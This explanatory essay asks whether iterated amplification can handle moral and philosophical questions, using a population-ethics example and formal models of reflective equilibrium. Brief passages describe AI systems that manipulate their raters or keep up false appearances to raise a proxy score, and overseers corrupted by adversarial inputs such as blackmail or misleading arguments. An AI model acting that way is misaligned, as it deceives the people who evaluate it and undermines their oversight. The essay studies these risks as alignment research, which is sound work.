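# Whether bounded amplification can do philosophy and ethics without open-ended reflection

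## What amplification is and what the objection says

In AI alignment research, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, amplification means having a person answer a question with the help of many calls to an AI assistant, so that together they are more capable than either alone. Its main proponent, Paul Christiano, published experiments on it with two colleagues in 2018, while he was at OpenAI. He wants to use it to train AI systems for work that no single person can check. The method depends on decomposition, which means dividing a question into smaller ones and combining their answers into an answer to the whole. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued for years that questions of ethics and philosophy may not divide this way, and that a system that manages to answer them anyway may no longer be limited and checkable, as its designers intended.

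### Why divide a task at all

A machine learning system improves through feedback, so someone or something has to tell good work from bad. The rules do this in Go, and a person can do it for photograph labels. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted to train systems for work "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such a job, or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Results arrive eventually, but anyone comparing designs for a transit system would wait about ten years for each data point.

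The usual substitute is a measure that is easy to collect, such as how satisfied users say they are. A capable system that optimises hard for such a measure may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings, since both raise the score. The cautious alternative is to train the system to copy a human expert. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, Ajeya Cotra explains that keeping a system within the range of known human behaviour makes it less likely to go badly wrong but severely limits what it can do.

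Dividing the task is meant to get past this limit. Someone who could never evaluate a plan for a whole metro network may still be able to judge whether the estimate for one tunnel is close to what similar tunnels cost. If every part of the job is this manageable, and someone can combine the parts sensibly, people will have produced the final answer by steps they could follow.

### The loop

One example in the 2018 paper is the question of which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. The scheme needs a human, H, and an assistant, A, which improves in rounds.

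1. H trains a first assistant, A[0], to imitate how H would answer short questions.
2. H receives the transport question and puts parts of it to copies of A[0]. How useful would each design be? What would each cost? What could go wrong? H reads the replies and decides. The team of H and the copies is Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slow and expensive, and it should decide better than A[0] alone.
3. Developers train a new assistant, A[1], to give straight away the answers that the slow team gives. This is distillation.
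4. H now works with copies of A[1]. A question such as "compare the total cost of the two designs", which took a team in the previous round, takes one call in this one, and H can spend the effort on something harder.

Each round is A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) more compactly writes Amp(M) for the procedure where a human answers a question with access to a model M, and training repeatedly makes M imitate Amp(M). In Cotra's version, A[0] is already nearly as able as H, whereas in the 2018 experiments the assistant starts by answering at random, so in the first round it effectively learns from H alone.

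Cotra compares this process to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have chosen. The two differ in an important way, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while only H's weighing of the replies determines which transport design is better. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how a person combines the sub-answers, and that combining them usually takes value judgements as well as facts.

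If the loop ran forever and distillation introduced no errors, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an imagined tree in which a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of themselves, who may do the same. HCH resembles a definition of Christiano's quoted in *Epistemology of HCH* (2021). He defines his considered judgement about a question as whatever he would say after a few days with an oracle that could tell him his considered judgement about any other question.

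The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can work when the right division is known. The assistant learned five algorithmic tasks. One was to apply a permutation (a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items) k times over, for k below 64. This task divides perfectly, because applying the reshuffling k times, then k times more to the result, is the same as applying it 2k times. The assistant learned the tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the true answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training used tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program did the dividing, and the authors say the experiments do not address whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

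For the real-world case, Christiano and colleagues argue that the assistants do not have to cooperate efficiently; they only have to help a little. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, the next assistant has something to learn from. Human organisations regularly outperform individuals, and copies of an assistant trained only to solve the problem in front of them should be free of office politics. The argument is reasonable for transport planning, but whether it carries over to ethics depends on whether a copy can get some small piece of an ethical question right by itself. The transport example already shows why someone might doubt that. Under the heading of cost, they list the problem of trading off costs now against costs later, and they divide it into three tasks: estimate interest rates, estimate the returns on other uses of the money, and "evaluate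 our intrinsic time preferences". An assistant can look up the interest rates, but philosophers and economists have long argued over how much less the future should count just for being the future. They include this question as a small task alongside the other two.

### The objection as a dilemma

Dai cares about such items because he thinks a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) he lists five ways this might happen in a world with advanced AI. People could solve the problems first and program in the answers. They could work out metaphilosophy, meaning what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right, and program that in. They could have AI learn philosophy from humans or simulated humans. They could halt technological progress and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or they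 could build AIs that stay under their users' control and hope that enough users care about philosophy. He thinks each of these would be hard to carry out without something going wrong. When a commenter asked whether the philosophy might only need to be good enough for a pretty good future, Dai said there was a significant chance that this would turn out to be easy, but thought it unwise to count on it.

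His case against amplification in particular is spread over several posts and comment threads, and the researcher Stuart Armstrong has supplied some of the argument too. Neither of them numbers the steps. Put together, they come to this:

1. Moral and philosophical questions do not divide into short, well-specified pieces that a person can answer without seeing the whole.
2. A scheme that hands out only such pieces will therefore fail on those questions.
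3. A scheme that succeeds on them must have removed the limits, by letting people see more, think for longer, or go on asking with no fixed end.
4. A scheme without the limits is deciding for itself what is worth pursuing, and over a long deliberation it may come to serve values that the original person would not endorse (value drift).

If all four hold, amplification either cannot do philosophy or can do it only without the limits that were supposed to make it safe.

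The dilemma depends on a distinction between bounded task delegation and open-ended value delegation. In bounded task delegation, a client hands over a specified piece of work with limits on time and scope, such as spending up to an hour finding five comparable tunnels and reporting what they cost. In open-ended value delegation, the client hands over the question of what is worth pursuing, with no fixed limit, such as working out what a city ought to want from its transport. The client can check the tunnel costs but has no separate answer to compare with the reply about what the city ought to want, and accepting that reply changes what the client will ask for next.

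Dai and Armstrong give different reasons for thinking that moral questions resist division. Dai's argument, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), is about tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot state. A translator uses her feel for a language when she reads a whole sentence, and Dai suspects that a person's sense of what would be helpful to somebody works in the same way. If he is right, that sense would be lost when each person sees only a small piece of the request, as some versions of the scheme require so that no input can mislead or corrupt anyone. Armstrong's argument, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), is about context. An assistant driving a virtuous person to an important meeting may perhaps run over a pigeon in a city that has too many, but the answer changes if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Sending the full context to every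 assistant defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and writing out every possible trade-off in advance would require the solution to ethics that the scheme was meant to do without.

Armstrong's point also applies to delegation between people, yet firms get by because employees share much unspoken background with whoever gave the order and can go back and ask. An assistant that imitates a human may have some of that background too, but it must see enough of the situation to use it. So the argument seems weaker against schemes that give each assistant a large piece of the task than against schemes that give each a tiny one.

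The other half of the dilemma is that keeping each piece small does not limit the size of the whole. A commenter on Cotra's summary worked out that if H consults two copies of the assistant in each round, and the first assistant contributes nothing, then A[n] is imitating a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After twenty rounds, that is just over a million people. If each of them thinks for only fifteen minutes, the system imitates a total of about thirty years of continuous thought.

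Good behaviour in one round does not guarantee it in the next, either. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the actions available to it. Armstrong grants that one can probably build an A[n+1] that behaves as well as A[n] on T[n] with P[n]. But the next round is meant to take on wider tasks, T[n+1], with more options, P[n+1], and A[n+1] might not behave well there. H's values are also partly contradictory, and H will settle the contradictions by choices made along the way, perhaps because some value didn't come to mind when it was needed. Armstrong thinks that without a clear destination, the rounds amount to a random walk through possible minds.

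Dai supplied part of the defence in a comment on Armstrong's post. He pointed out that Christiano wants the assistants to be corrigible, meaning helpful to the user and careful to keep the user in control, rather than to pursue values at all. A small mistake in learning corrigibility may do less harm than a small mistake in learning values, though Dai added that this advantage might be illusory.

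Replying in the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano calls value drift over a long deliberation an important unsolved question that would remain even if his approach worked. He also says that amplification need not be what solves philosophy in the long run. The system can admit ignorance or pass the question to some other process, though moral progress might then fall behind other kinds of progress. He thus accepts that a bounded scheme may fail at philosophy but denies that this would be fatal. Dai answers that a system needs some philosophical competence just to notice when it should admit ignorance. He fears a confident wrong answer, so a system that reliably answered "I don't know" would greatly weaken his objection.

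William Saunders, another alignment researcher, took a position between them in the same thread. He thought versions of amplification that show each person more information could be generally competent but might end up working against the user, while versions that show very little could avoid that risk but not be competent enough to be useful. He was unsure whether any version in between would be both safe and competent enough, and wanted experiments to find out.

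### Three questions to put to any scheme

Much of this disagreement is about where the limits are, and a scheme can be limited in some places and not others. A reader can locate a scheme's limits by asking three questions.

1. **Is each piece bounded?** In the 2018 experiments it was. The system asked a fixed number of sub-questions and then had to give an answer. A piece such as "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" can have a time limit and still have no clear scope.
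2. **Is the whole bounded?** Cotra's pseudocode for the loop consists of the instruction to repeat, with no condition for stopping. AlphaGo Zero stops improving when its network can no longer learn anything from the search, but nobody has shown that moral deliberation settles down in the same way.
3. **Who decides that an answer is final?** In the transport example H does, after reading the replies. H's verdict then becomes training material for the next assistant, whose replies H will rely on when the next question comes.

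## A moral question divided into short tasks

Population ethics compares worlds containing different numbers of people. Its best-known problem is whether a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a small, very happy one. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed that a few principles most people find obvious lead to the answer yes. He disliked that answer and named it the Repugnant Conclusion. The problem already comes in short steps, which makes it a fair test for amplification.

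Huemer (2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance*. His version of the argument for it needs only three imaginary worlds. Each life in them has a level of welfare, expressed as a number. At 0, a person has no reason either to continue their life or to end it, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
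| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

Huemer compares the worlds only by the welfare of the people in them and leaves out justice, freedom, knowledge and the rest.

Suppose H, the human in the amplification loop, receives the question "Is Z better than A?" H divides it into three tasks and sends each to a separate worker, a copy of the assistant that sees only its own task and has an hour to do it.

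*Addition* is the claim that A+ is better than A. The worker can reason that the original million people each gain a point and that 99 million others get lives they would be glad to have. Huemer supports the claim with a principle he calls Modal Pareto: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would prefer the same one out of self-interest, that world is better. A worker who thinks merely possible people should not count reaches the same conclusion, because the original million are better off in A+.

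*Equalising* is the claim that Z is better than A+. The two worlds contain the same people, but Z has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. To reject the claim, the worker would have to think that equality is bad in itself, and Huemer says almost nobody believes that.

*Transitivity* is the claim that if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. One argument for it is the money pump. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a small fee for each swap and can end up with the fruit they started with and less money. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject Transitivity, but Huemer points out that even they admit its intuitive appeal.

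H gets back three answers of "probably yes" and concludes that Z is probably better than A. The division has worked so far, because every piece had a clear scope and a time limit, and a reader could check the reasoning in each. A problem arises when H also sends the original question, without the argument, to a fourth worker, because most philosophers who consider it directly say that Z is worse.

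### Four answers that do not fit together

Let each worker report a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose Addition, Equalising and Transitivity each get 0.8. Each then has a 0.2 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.6. That leaves a chance of at least 0.4 that all three are true, and whenever they are all true, Z is better than A:

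P(Z is better than A) ≥ 1 − (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4

If the three doubts were independent, the figure would be 0.8³ = 0.512, but it is at least 0.4 however they are related. The worker who judged the conclusion directly reports 0.1, so H now has four numbers that no one could consistently hold at once.

H could repair them in many ways. H could raise the conclusion to 0.4, lower all three premises to 0.7, or lower only Transitivity or only Addition to 0.5. The arithmetic also permits any number of mixtures. But these repairs amount to very different beliefs. Giving up Transitivity would change H's mind about every future comparison, while raising the conclusion would change H's mind about huge populations. None of the workers can tell H which repair is right, because the one that judged Addition never saw Z and the one that judged the conclusion never saw an argument for it.

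Even to notice the conflict, someone has to see all four answers together. Comparing the workers' answers two or three at a time would reveal nothing wrong, because any three are consistent. For example, a person can accept Addition and Equalising and deny the conclusion if they doubt Transitivity. A hundred moral claims contain about 3.9 million groups of four. A computer could search them all if somebody first wrote the claims in logical form, so detecting conflicts is probably the easier half of the problem.

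Real people's credences show a similar gap. Fourteen people who answered a small online survey, *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, gave median credences of 85.5% to a version of Addition, 90% to Equalising and 98% to Transitivity. To be consistent, a single person with those credences would have to give the conclusion at least 73.5%. Only six of the respondents put a number on the conclusion, and their median was 27.5%. This doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, because those six were also more doubtful about the premises. When the survey's author multiplied together each person's credences in the premises, the median product for the six was also 27.5%. They may have doubted the premises from the start, or they may have lowered their credences after seeing where the premises led. Six people are too few to tell. Respondents could revise their credences in this way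 because they saw the whole survey, unlike a worker who sees only one premise.

### Adjusting everything at once

Philosophers most often name reflective equilibrium as the method for such conflicts. A person starts with judgements they already hold, looks for principles that would account for them, and then goes back and forth, revising the judgements or the principles until the two agree. Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it in 1971. In *Reflective equilibrium*, an introduction to a dozen recent papers on the subject, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) note that some philosophers consider it simply the method of philosophy.

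In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wrote that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular cases up to formal conditions on a moral theory. So "better than is transitive" and "Z is worse than A" both count as considered judgements, and neither automatically takes priority. Michael Schmidt, in one of the papers that Brun and colleagues introduce, tries to state the least that anyone must do to count as using the method. He requires the person to search as widely as possible and to consider their beliefs as a whole, neither of which a worker with one premise and an hour can do.

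The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, which would make the problem worse if it is correct. On this view, something that counts in favour of a belief or an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. In ethics, the pleasure an action gives somebody usually counts in its favour, but few people would say that a torturer's pleasure counts in favour of torture.

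Something like this could happen to Addition. The worker counted 99 million extra lives in favour of A+. A person might object to A+ because it makes the further move to Z an improvement, and would then want to know whether Z is available before deciding how good A+ is. The worker has no reason to consider whether Z is available, because its task mentions only A and A+. Huemer would object that the value of a world does not depend on which other worlds are available, and his whole argument assumes that worlds can be ranked this way. But that assumption is part of the dispute, and H accepted it without noticing by writing the task as a comparison of two worlds.

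Philosophers who believe in general principles usually reply to Dancy that he has described the reasons incompletely. If the full reason is "it looks red and I have taken no drug", its force never changes. This may well be right, but it doesn't help H much. A complete reason has to list every condition that could reverse it, and H would have to know which conditions to include before sending out the task. In practice, the worker needs much the same background whichever side is right.

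### An answer that may change without notice

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai gives a broader account of why philosophy resists fixed limits. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. He suspects that it may be able to solve any kind of problem, though very slowly, so he compares it to an unusual kind of computer.

An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and halts. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has described a more general machine that can edit what it has already printed and need never halt. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only finitely many edits and the output that remains is correct. Someone watching the output of such a machine knows that it will reach the right answer eventually, but never knows whether it already has. Dai thinks philosophy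 is a lot like this, because people keep changing their minds as new arguments and counterarguments arrive.

A commenter on the essay gave an example that fits the comparison well, though he offered it as a rare case of consensus. He wrote that philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for 2,300 years, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Someone who checked the accepted answer in 1900 would have found one that had stood since Plato. A short deadline is unlikely to stop a process like that at the right moment.

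Mathematics is different because, as another commenter explained, a long proof is a series of small steps that each take a short, fixed time to check. A thousand people who check one step each can therefore vouch for the whole proof. Philosophers have no agreed set of permitted steps, and anyone can raise a new objection to any step at any time, or object to the objection. This is also why Dai doubts that a fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical question. The worker who approved Addition worked conscientiously for an hour, but its approval does not verify Addition the way a mathematician's check verifies a line of algebra.

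Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

1. Propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
2. Evaluate the ones that exist.
3. Update some hidden state, in the light of past arguments, which changes how one does the proposing and the evaluating.

He considers a plan in which engineers train a model to evaluate arguments as people do, then use ordinary optimisation to search for the arguments it rates highest. He thinks this has some chance of working out well. But the plan leaves out how people propose arguments, for which there is little training data, and how they update their views, which nobody can observe. Without a deeper understanding of what philosophy is, he sees no way to be confident that these omissions won't lead to disaster in the long run.

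In the population example, the workers only evaluate what Parfit proposed. Huemer's paper shows how a worker's hidden state might change. He argues that people cannot really imagine large numbers and that all numbers beyond a certain size feel the same, so the intuition that Z is worse than A deserves less trust than most. A worker who is persuaded will rate Z differently, and will probably also be warier of their reaction to the next question about billions of people. When the worker's hour ends, that change is lost except for what they wrote down, which would leave out any tacit knowledge.

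H is in a better position because H reads the replies, carries on to the next question, and presumably gets wiser or at least changes. So amplification keeps Dai's third part but leaves most of it to H. This is a problem because H's thinking then has no limit like the one H imposed on the workers, and nobody checks it.

It is hard to judge how far anyone is from a better theory. Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not making much progress on his own and that almost nobody else was working on the subject. When a commenter suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, he agreed that this was possible. If there is none, H's four numbers may have several equally good repairs, and the reason for caution would instead be that the scheme would produce one of them as though it were the only correct one.

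### Who finds the division

The discussion so far has assumed that H knows how to divide the question. One commenter on Dai's essay said that philosophers are terrible at finding answers but skilled at cutting a manageable piece off a big question so that some science can work on it. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis similarly defines philosophical reasoning as finding the assumptions that allow people to split some part of reality into pieces and study them separately. Physics, economics and psychology all began this way, and a physicist today needs no training in psychology.

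Ruthenis gives a test for a good division. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the detailed facts about some system, and let y be a summary of it. The summary is a good one if

P(xᵢ | y and all the other x's) ≈ P(xᵢ | y)

An engineer who knows a spinning gear's speed and material learns almost nothing more about one fragment by examining another, so those two facts summarize the gear. On this view, philosophy is the work of finding such summaries. Using a summary that somebody has already found isn't philosophy, though it can be difficult, as when engineers turn the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers. Finding a summary seems to take a partly random search through many candidate divisions and a large stock of examples to test them on.

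H's division of the population question fails this test because the answers still depend on each other. Anyone who learns that the conclusion is very unlikely has reason to reconsider Addition. H could make the answers independent by first telling every worker which theory of population ethics to use. If the theory is that a world is better whenever its total welfare is greater, the workers only have to add up welfare. But H mostly wanted help choosing the theory.

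The history of the example supports the same conclusion. In Parfit's original argument, the extra people arrive and the first million stay exactly as they were. Huemer raised each of the million from 100 points to 101 to avoid objections from critics who think that a change can only be an improvement if it is better for somebody in particular. The change is trivial to make, but Huemer had to know the objections to see that it was needed, whereas the workers received the altered example without having to work this out.

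A defender of amplification could answer that H can also delegate the work of dividing the question. One worker could propose ten ways of dividing it, and others could look for faults in each. Ruthenis's account doesn't rule this out, since a search can be limited, and he thinks there must be shortcuts that keep it manageable. But a worker has to see the whole question to divide it. Its task would have a time limit but no limit on scope, like the request to evaluate a society's time preferences in the transport example.

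### Sending the conflict back up

H's natural next step is to treat the conflict among the four numbers as a new question and ask another worker which answer to revise. A commenter on Dai's 2019 essay imagined a similar process, in which an AI service for philosophy would ask its user a series of simpler questions and then, given some method of reconciling the answers, show what they implied about the hard one.

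Huemer's paper even offers a method. He lists five questions to ask about an intuition that has come under suspicion, and a yes to any of them counts in favour of revising it:

1. Does it conflict with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared?
2. Is there a plausible account of the biases or mistakes that might produce it?
3. Is there more than one independent argument against it?
4. Is it a bare intuition, without support from other intuitions or a satisfactory explanation?
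5. Does the contrary view have a natural explanation?

H could ask all five questions about each of the four claims, which makes twenty short tasks. Some are at least partly empirical. For instance, Huemer suspects that people who compare A with Z imagine living in each world and notice that they would rather live in A, a comparison that ignores how many people live in Z. Psychologists could test whether people do this. Huemer asks all five questions about the intuition that Z is worse and answers yes to each.

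This seems to me the most promising version of the scheme for a problem of this kind.

It gives H reasons for trusting some answers less than others, and a reader can check each reason separately. But Huemer says that none of the five questions is decisive, and he doesn't assign them weights, so someone still has to weigh twenty replies against each other. He also grants that it can be rational to reject a premise just because the conclusion is so implausible. Most people know that things move even if they can't say what is wrong with Zeno's argument that nothing does. Philosophers who reject the Repugnant Conclusion treat Parfit's argument the same way.

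H could also delegate the weighing by asking how much each of the five questions should count. The answer may conflict with something else H believes, which creates another conflict to delegate. Either H caps the number of rounds, in which case the last answer stands because the rounds ran out, or H reads everything and decides, as a judge does with expert witnesses. The second option may be sensible, but it leaves H with a task as large as the original question.

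### Reflective equilibrium as a computer program

The weighing might not need a person if somebody could write down its rules. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, did this for a simplified form of reflective equilibrium. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. A formula scores each combination of commitments and theory:

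Achievement = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1, and in the main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Each of the three measures has the form 1 − x², where x is a fraction that grows as things get worse. If N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, then:

- For *account*, which is how well the theory fits the commitments, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for every sentence it implies that the person has no view on. Divide by N to get x.
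- For *systematicity*, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that the theory implies.
- For *faithfulness*, x is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by N.

The program begins with the starting commitments and picks the theory with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It alternates these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the program always stops, since there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments and the score never falls.

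In the population question, the formula can't decide which commitments a person should give up. The pool contains Addition, Equalising, Transitivity and the conclusion, and the person starts by accepting the three premises and denying the conclusion. Any three of these four commitments rule out the fourth, so the formula treats them all alike. For every outcome that keeps some commitments and gives up others, another outcome gives up a different selection and has exactly the same score. When scores tie, the program chooses at random.

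Adding a general principle breaks the tie. One such principle is that a world is better whenever its total welfare is greater, which implies all three premises and the conclusion. With the weights above, the program adopts this principle, reverses the person's denial that Z is better, and stops with a score of 0.996. If the added principle is instead that a world is better whenever its average welfare is greater, the program drops Addition and keeps the denial, because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. The score is again 0.996. If both principles are in the pool from the start, the program again chooses at random. If the average principle is added only after the program has settled on the total one, the program keeps the total one.

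So the rules are explicit, and the verdict on Z depends on which principles somebody thought to include and when. Beisbart and colleagues have written down one of Dai's three parts, the evaluating. Their program proposes nothing from outside the pool, and its weights never change in response to what it has considered. The proof that it stops depends on both restrictions, since a new sentence creates new combinations and a change of weights can lower the score of the current combination. They present the model as a simplification that others can extend. It does well at showing that reflective equilibrium is a coherent idea, but it does not show that philosophy comes to an end.

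Its steps aren't small, either. To choose a theory, the program looks through every consistent set of sentences in the pool. A pool of seven sentences has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible positions, because a person can accept, reject or have no view on each. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) mentions a detailed application of the method to the precautionary principle that involves more than a hundred elements, which would mean over 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions. Beisbart and colleagues admit that such large steps depart from the piecemeal adjustment philosophers usually describe, and they suggest a rule that changes at most one commitment at a time.

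In simulations, smaller steps led to the best result less often. In the original model, with 500 random starting points, 95% of the end points had the highest score available, and 88% did when the weights varied at random instead. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much wider range of simulations and included variants that search only near the current position. In the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, they report that between 33% and 54% of the end points of these local variants had the highest score. One local variant reached only 14% of the best combinations that existed, compared with 49% for the original model. They warn that the results depend heavily on the setup and refuse to rank the variants in general.

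According to a short summary of *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, all the variants were good at producing consistent results. As the pool grew, the best at this was the same local variant that reached only 14% of the best combinations. So small steps can probably remove the contradiction between the four numbers, but they may also stop at a consistent set when a better one exists, and H would see no sign of it.

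The starting commitments also matter. Freivogel ran the original model on 26,000 setups, and 13,621 of them led to at least one full equilibrium, one with the best available score and a theory that implies exactly the person's commitments. Of these setups, 10,440 (77%) led to only one full equilibrium. He then compared pairs of these single-equilibrium setups that had the same sentences but different starting commitments. In 648 of the 2,444 pairs (27%), both setups reached the same equilibrium.

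Copies of H all begin with H's commitments, so the 77% is the relevant figure within one amplification scheme. In the remaining setups, random choices between tied options were enough to produce different results. The 27% is relevant to the choice of H. If two cities chose different people as H, they might well get different answers about Z, each fully justified by the standards of the model. Freivogel doesn't find this alarming. He thinks more than one view can be justified, and he found that the process brought people closer together, raising the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%. He adds that real people would think again if they learned that others had reached different conclusions.

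Workers who can't see each other's answers can't reconsider their own in response. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found that it was surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a few equilibria, even though every member reached one. In a later paper that Brun and colleagues summarise, the same two researchers let members communicate, and denser networks made agreement more likely. But members in that model treat each other's earlier verdicts as precedents, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

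One commenter on Dai's essay proposed using agreement as the signal to stop. Researchers would build successively better models of philosophical reasoning and compare their answers with each other and with those of people reasoning in protected conditions. If the models' answers continued to agree as the models improved, people could act on an answer that most of the models rated acceptable and not disastrous. Dai thought this could work but would be much riskier than first understanding philosophy properly, because the models might all fail on a whole class of philosophical problems that nobody had yet recognised and so nobody would test for.

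## Overseers who see only small fragments of a task

The workers in the population example had an hour each and could read a whole premise. The version of amplification that Christiano considers most likely to work gives them far less. In October 2016 he came up with security amplification, which is meant to make a system harder to corrupt as it grows, partly by showing each person only very short messages. Dai wrote *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* mostly in reply to Christiano's essay *Universality and security amplification*.

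The size of this change was easy to miss. In March 2016 Dai had told Christiano that he pictured the first assistant as a copy of a person's mind that could think for one day and then had to write down anything worth keeping before being reset. Christiano did not object. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, separated the two designs and named them. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and reads as much of the input as they can in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a fixed, finite list, and this limit covers replies from other copies as well as the original question. Saunders warns readers who find the high-bandwidth design plausible not to count Christiano's optimism about the low-bandwidth design as further support for their view.

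### Why the messages are short

Some inputs might turn a helpful overseer into a harmful one. Saunders mentions misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail, and the human equivalent of the doctored images that fool image classifiers. An attacker could plant such an input, or a copy of the overseer could come across it by chance. The corrupted copy could then pass it on to others.

Size makes this worse. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting such an input, independently of everyone else. Twenty rounds of the loop can imitate just over a million people, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is

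1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,048,575 ≈ 0.65

Christiano wants to limit the possible messages to a list short enough for people to verify that nothing on it corrupts the overseer. He speculated that a list of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and a list of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculated how much a message could contain at each size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ messages cover every phrase of two words, and 10³⁰ cover every phrase of about seven. For images in sixteen shades of grey, the equivalent range is 6 to 24 pixels. If checking one message takes a minute, a large organisation could check 10⁸ of them in about 830 working years of labour, but nobody could check 10³⁰.

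If the list is finite, someone could record what the human does with every message on it and replace the human with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do philosophy, even with an enormous number of calls to itself, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

The limit also creates a particular problem for philosophy. Huemer's argument that people cannot imagine large numbers is meant to change the reader's mind, and it takes far more than seven words. Because the limit restricts length regardless of whether an argument is sound, it will usually stop good arguments as well as bad ones from persuading an overseer.

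### Working through pointers

A person who sees only a few words at a time can still contribute to a large task, because a message may contain pointers to other messages. Christiano calls this meta-execution. He writes a pointer as a pair of curly brackets around whatever it refers to. One of his examples, in the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, is a request for facts that relate humans, age and the ocean, which gets the answer "One fact is {young humans do not know how to swim in the ocean}". The overseer who receives this answer can hand the part in brackets to another copy without opening it. Large bodies of knowledge become trees of short messages, with most of the content further down.

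Pointers help with part of the population problem. H had four inconsistent credences, and someone had to see all four at once to notice. A low-bandwidth overseer could receive the message that claims {a}, {b} and {c} each have a credence of 0.8 and together imply {d}, which has a credence of 0.1. Four credences given to one decimal place have fewer than 15,000 possible combinations, so they fit easily within the limit. The overseer could see the conflict without knowing that {d} is about a huge population with lives barely worth living.

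Choosing which claim to give up is harder, because no overseer in the tree ever reads the description of Z next to the argument for it. The overseer can ask a copy whether {d} deserves less trust than {a}, but that copy also sees only a few words and answers in a few words.

Christiano argues that small views can add up to a large judgement. Saunders quotes him describing a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who may look at only one pixel. One player says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. When challenged, the player makes the simpler claim that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at 60 degrees. The claims keep getting simpler until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge checks. Christiano had played three rounds and thought the honest player could win quite easily. An amplified system could follow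 the same steps in reverse, starting from pixels and building up to "cat".

Three informal rounds are not much evidence, but the idea is sensible for pictures, because a claim about a cat's ear depends on the pixels and everyone can agree on the colour of a pixel. It is much less clear what similarly basic, agreed facts an argument about whether Z is better than A would depend on.

### One sentence, taken apart

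Christiano and Dai argued over translation more than any other example. A translator's feel for a language may lie in neural connections formed through exposure to whole sentences in context, and these connections may respond properly only to similar inputs. If so, copies of her who each see only two words can't use that knowledge.

Christiano recognized this problem. In a passage that Dai quotes in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he proposes to keep dividing tasks anyway and accepts that the system will lose some abilities. He says this effectively replaces the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

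Dai asked how such an overseer could match the best translation software. The only way he could think of was for each person to imitate one tiny part of the software's neural network and ignore everything they knew about the meanings of words. Christiano thought it would be more natural for the system to first turn the source text into an explicit description of its meaning, and then turn that description into text in the other language. Dai asked to see one path through the tree for a sentence he had picked because it is subtly ambiguous. It starts "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time".

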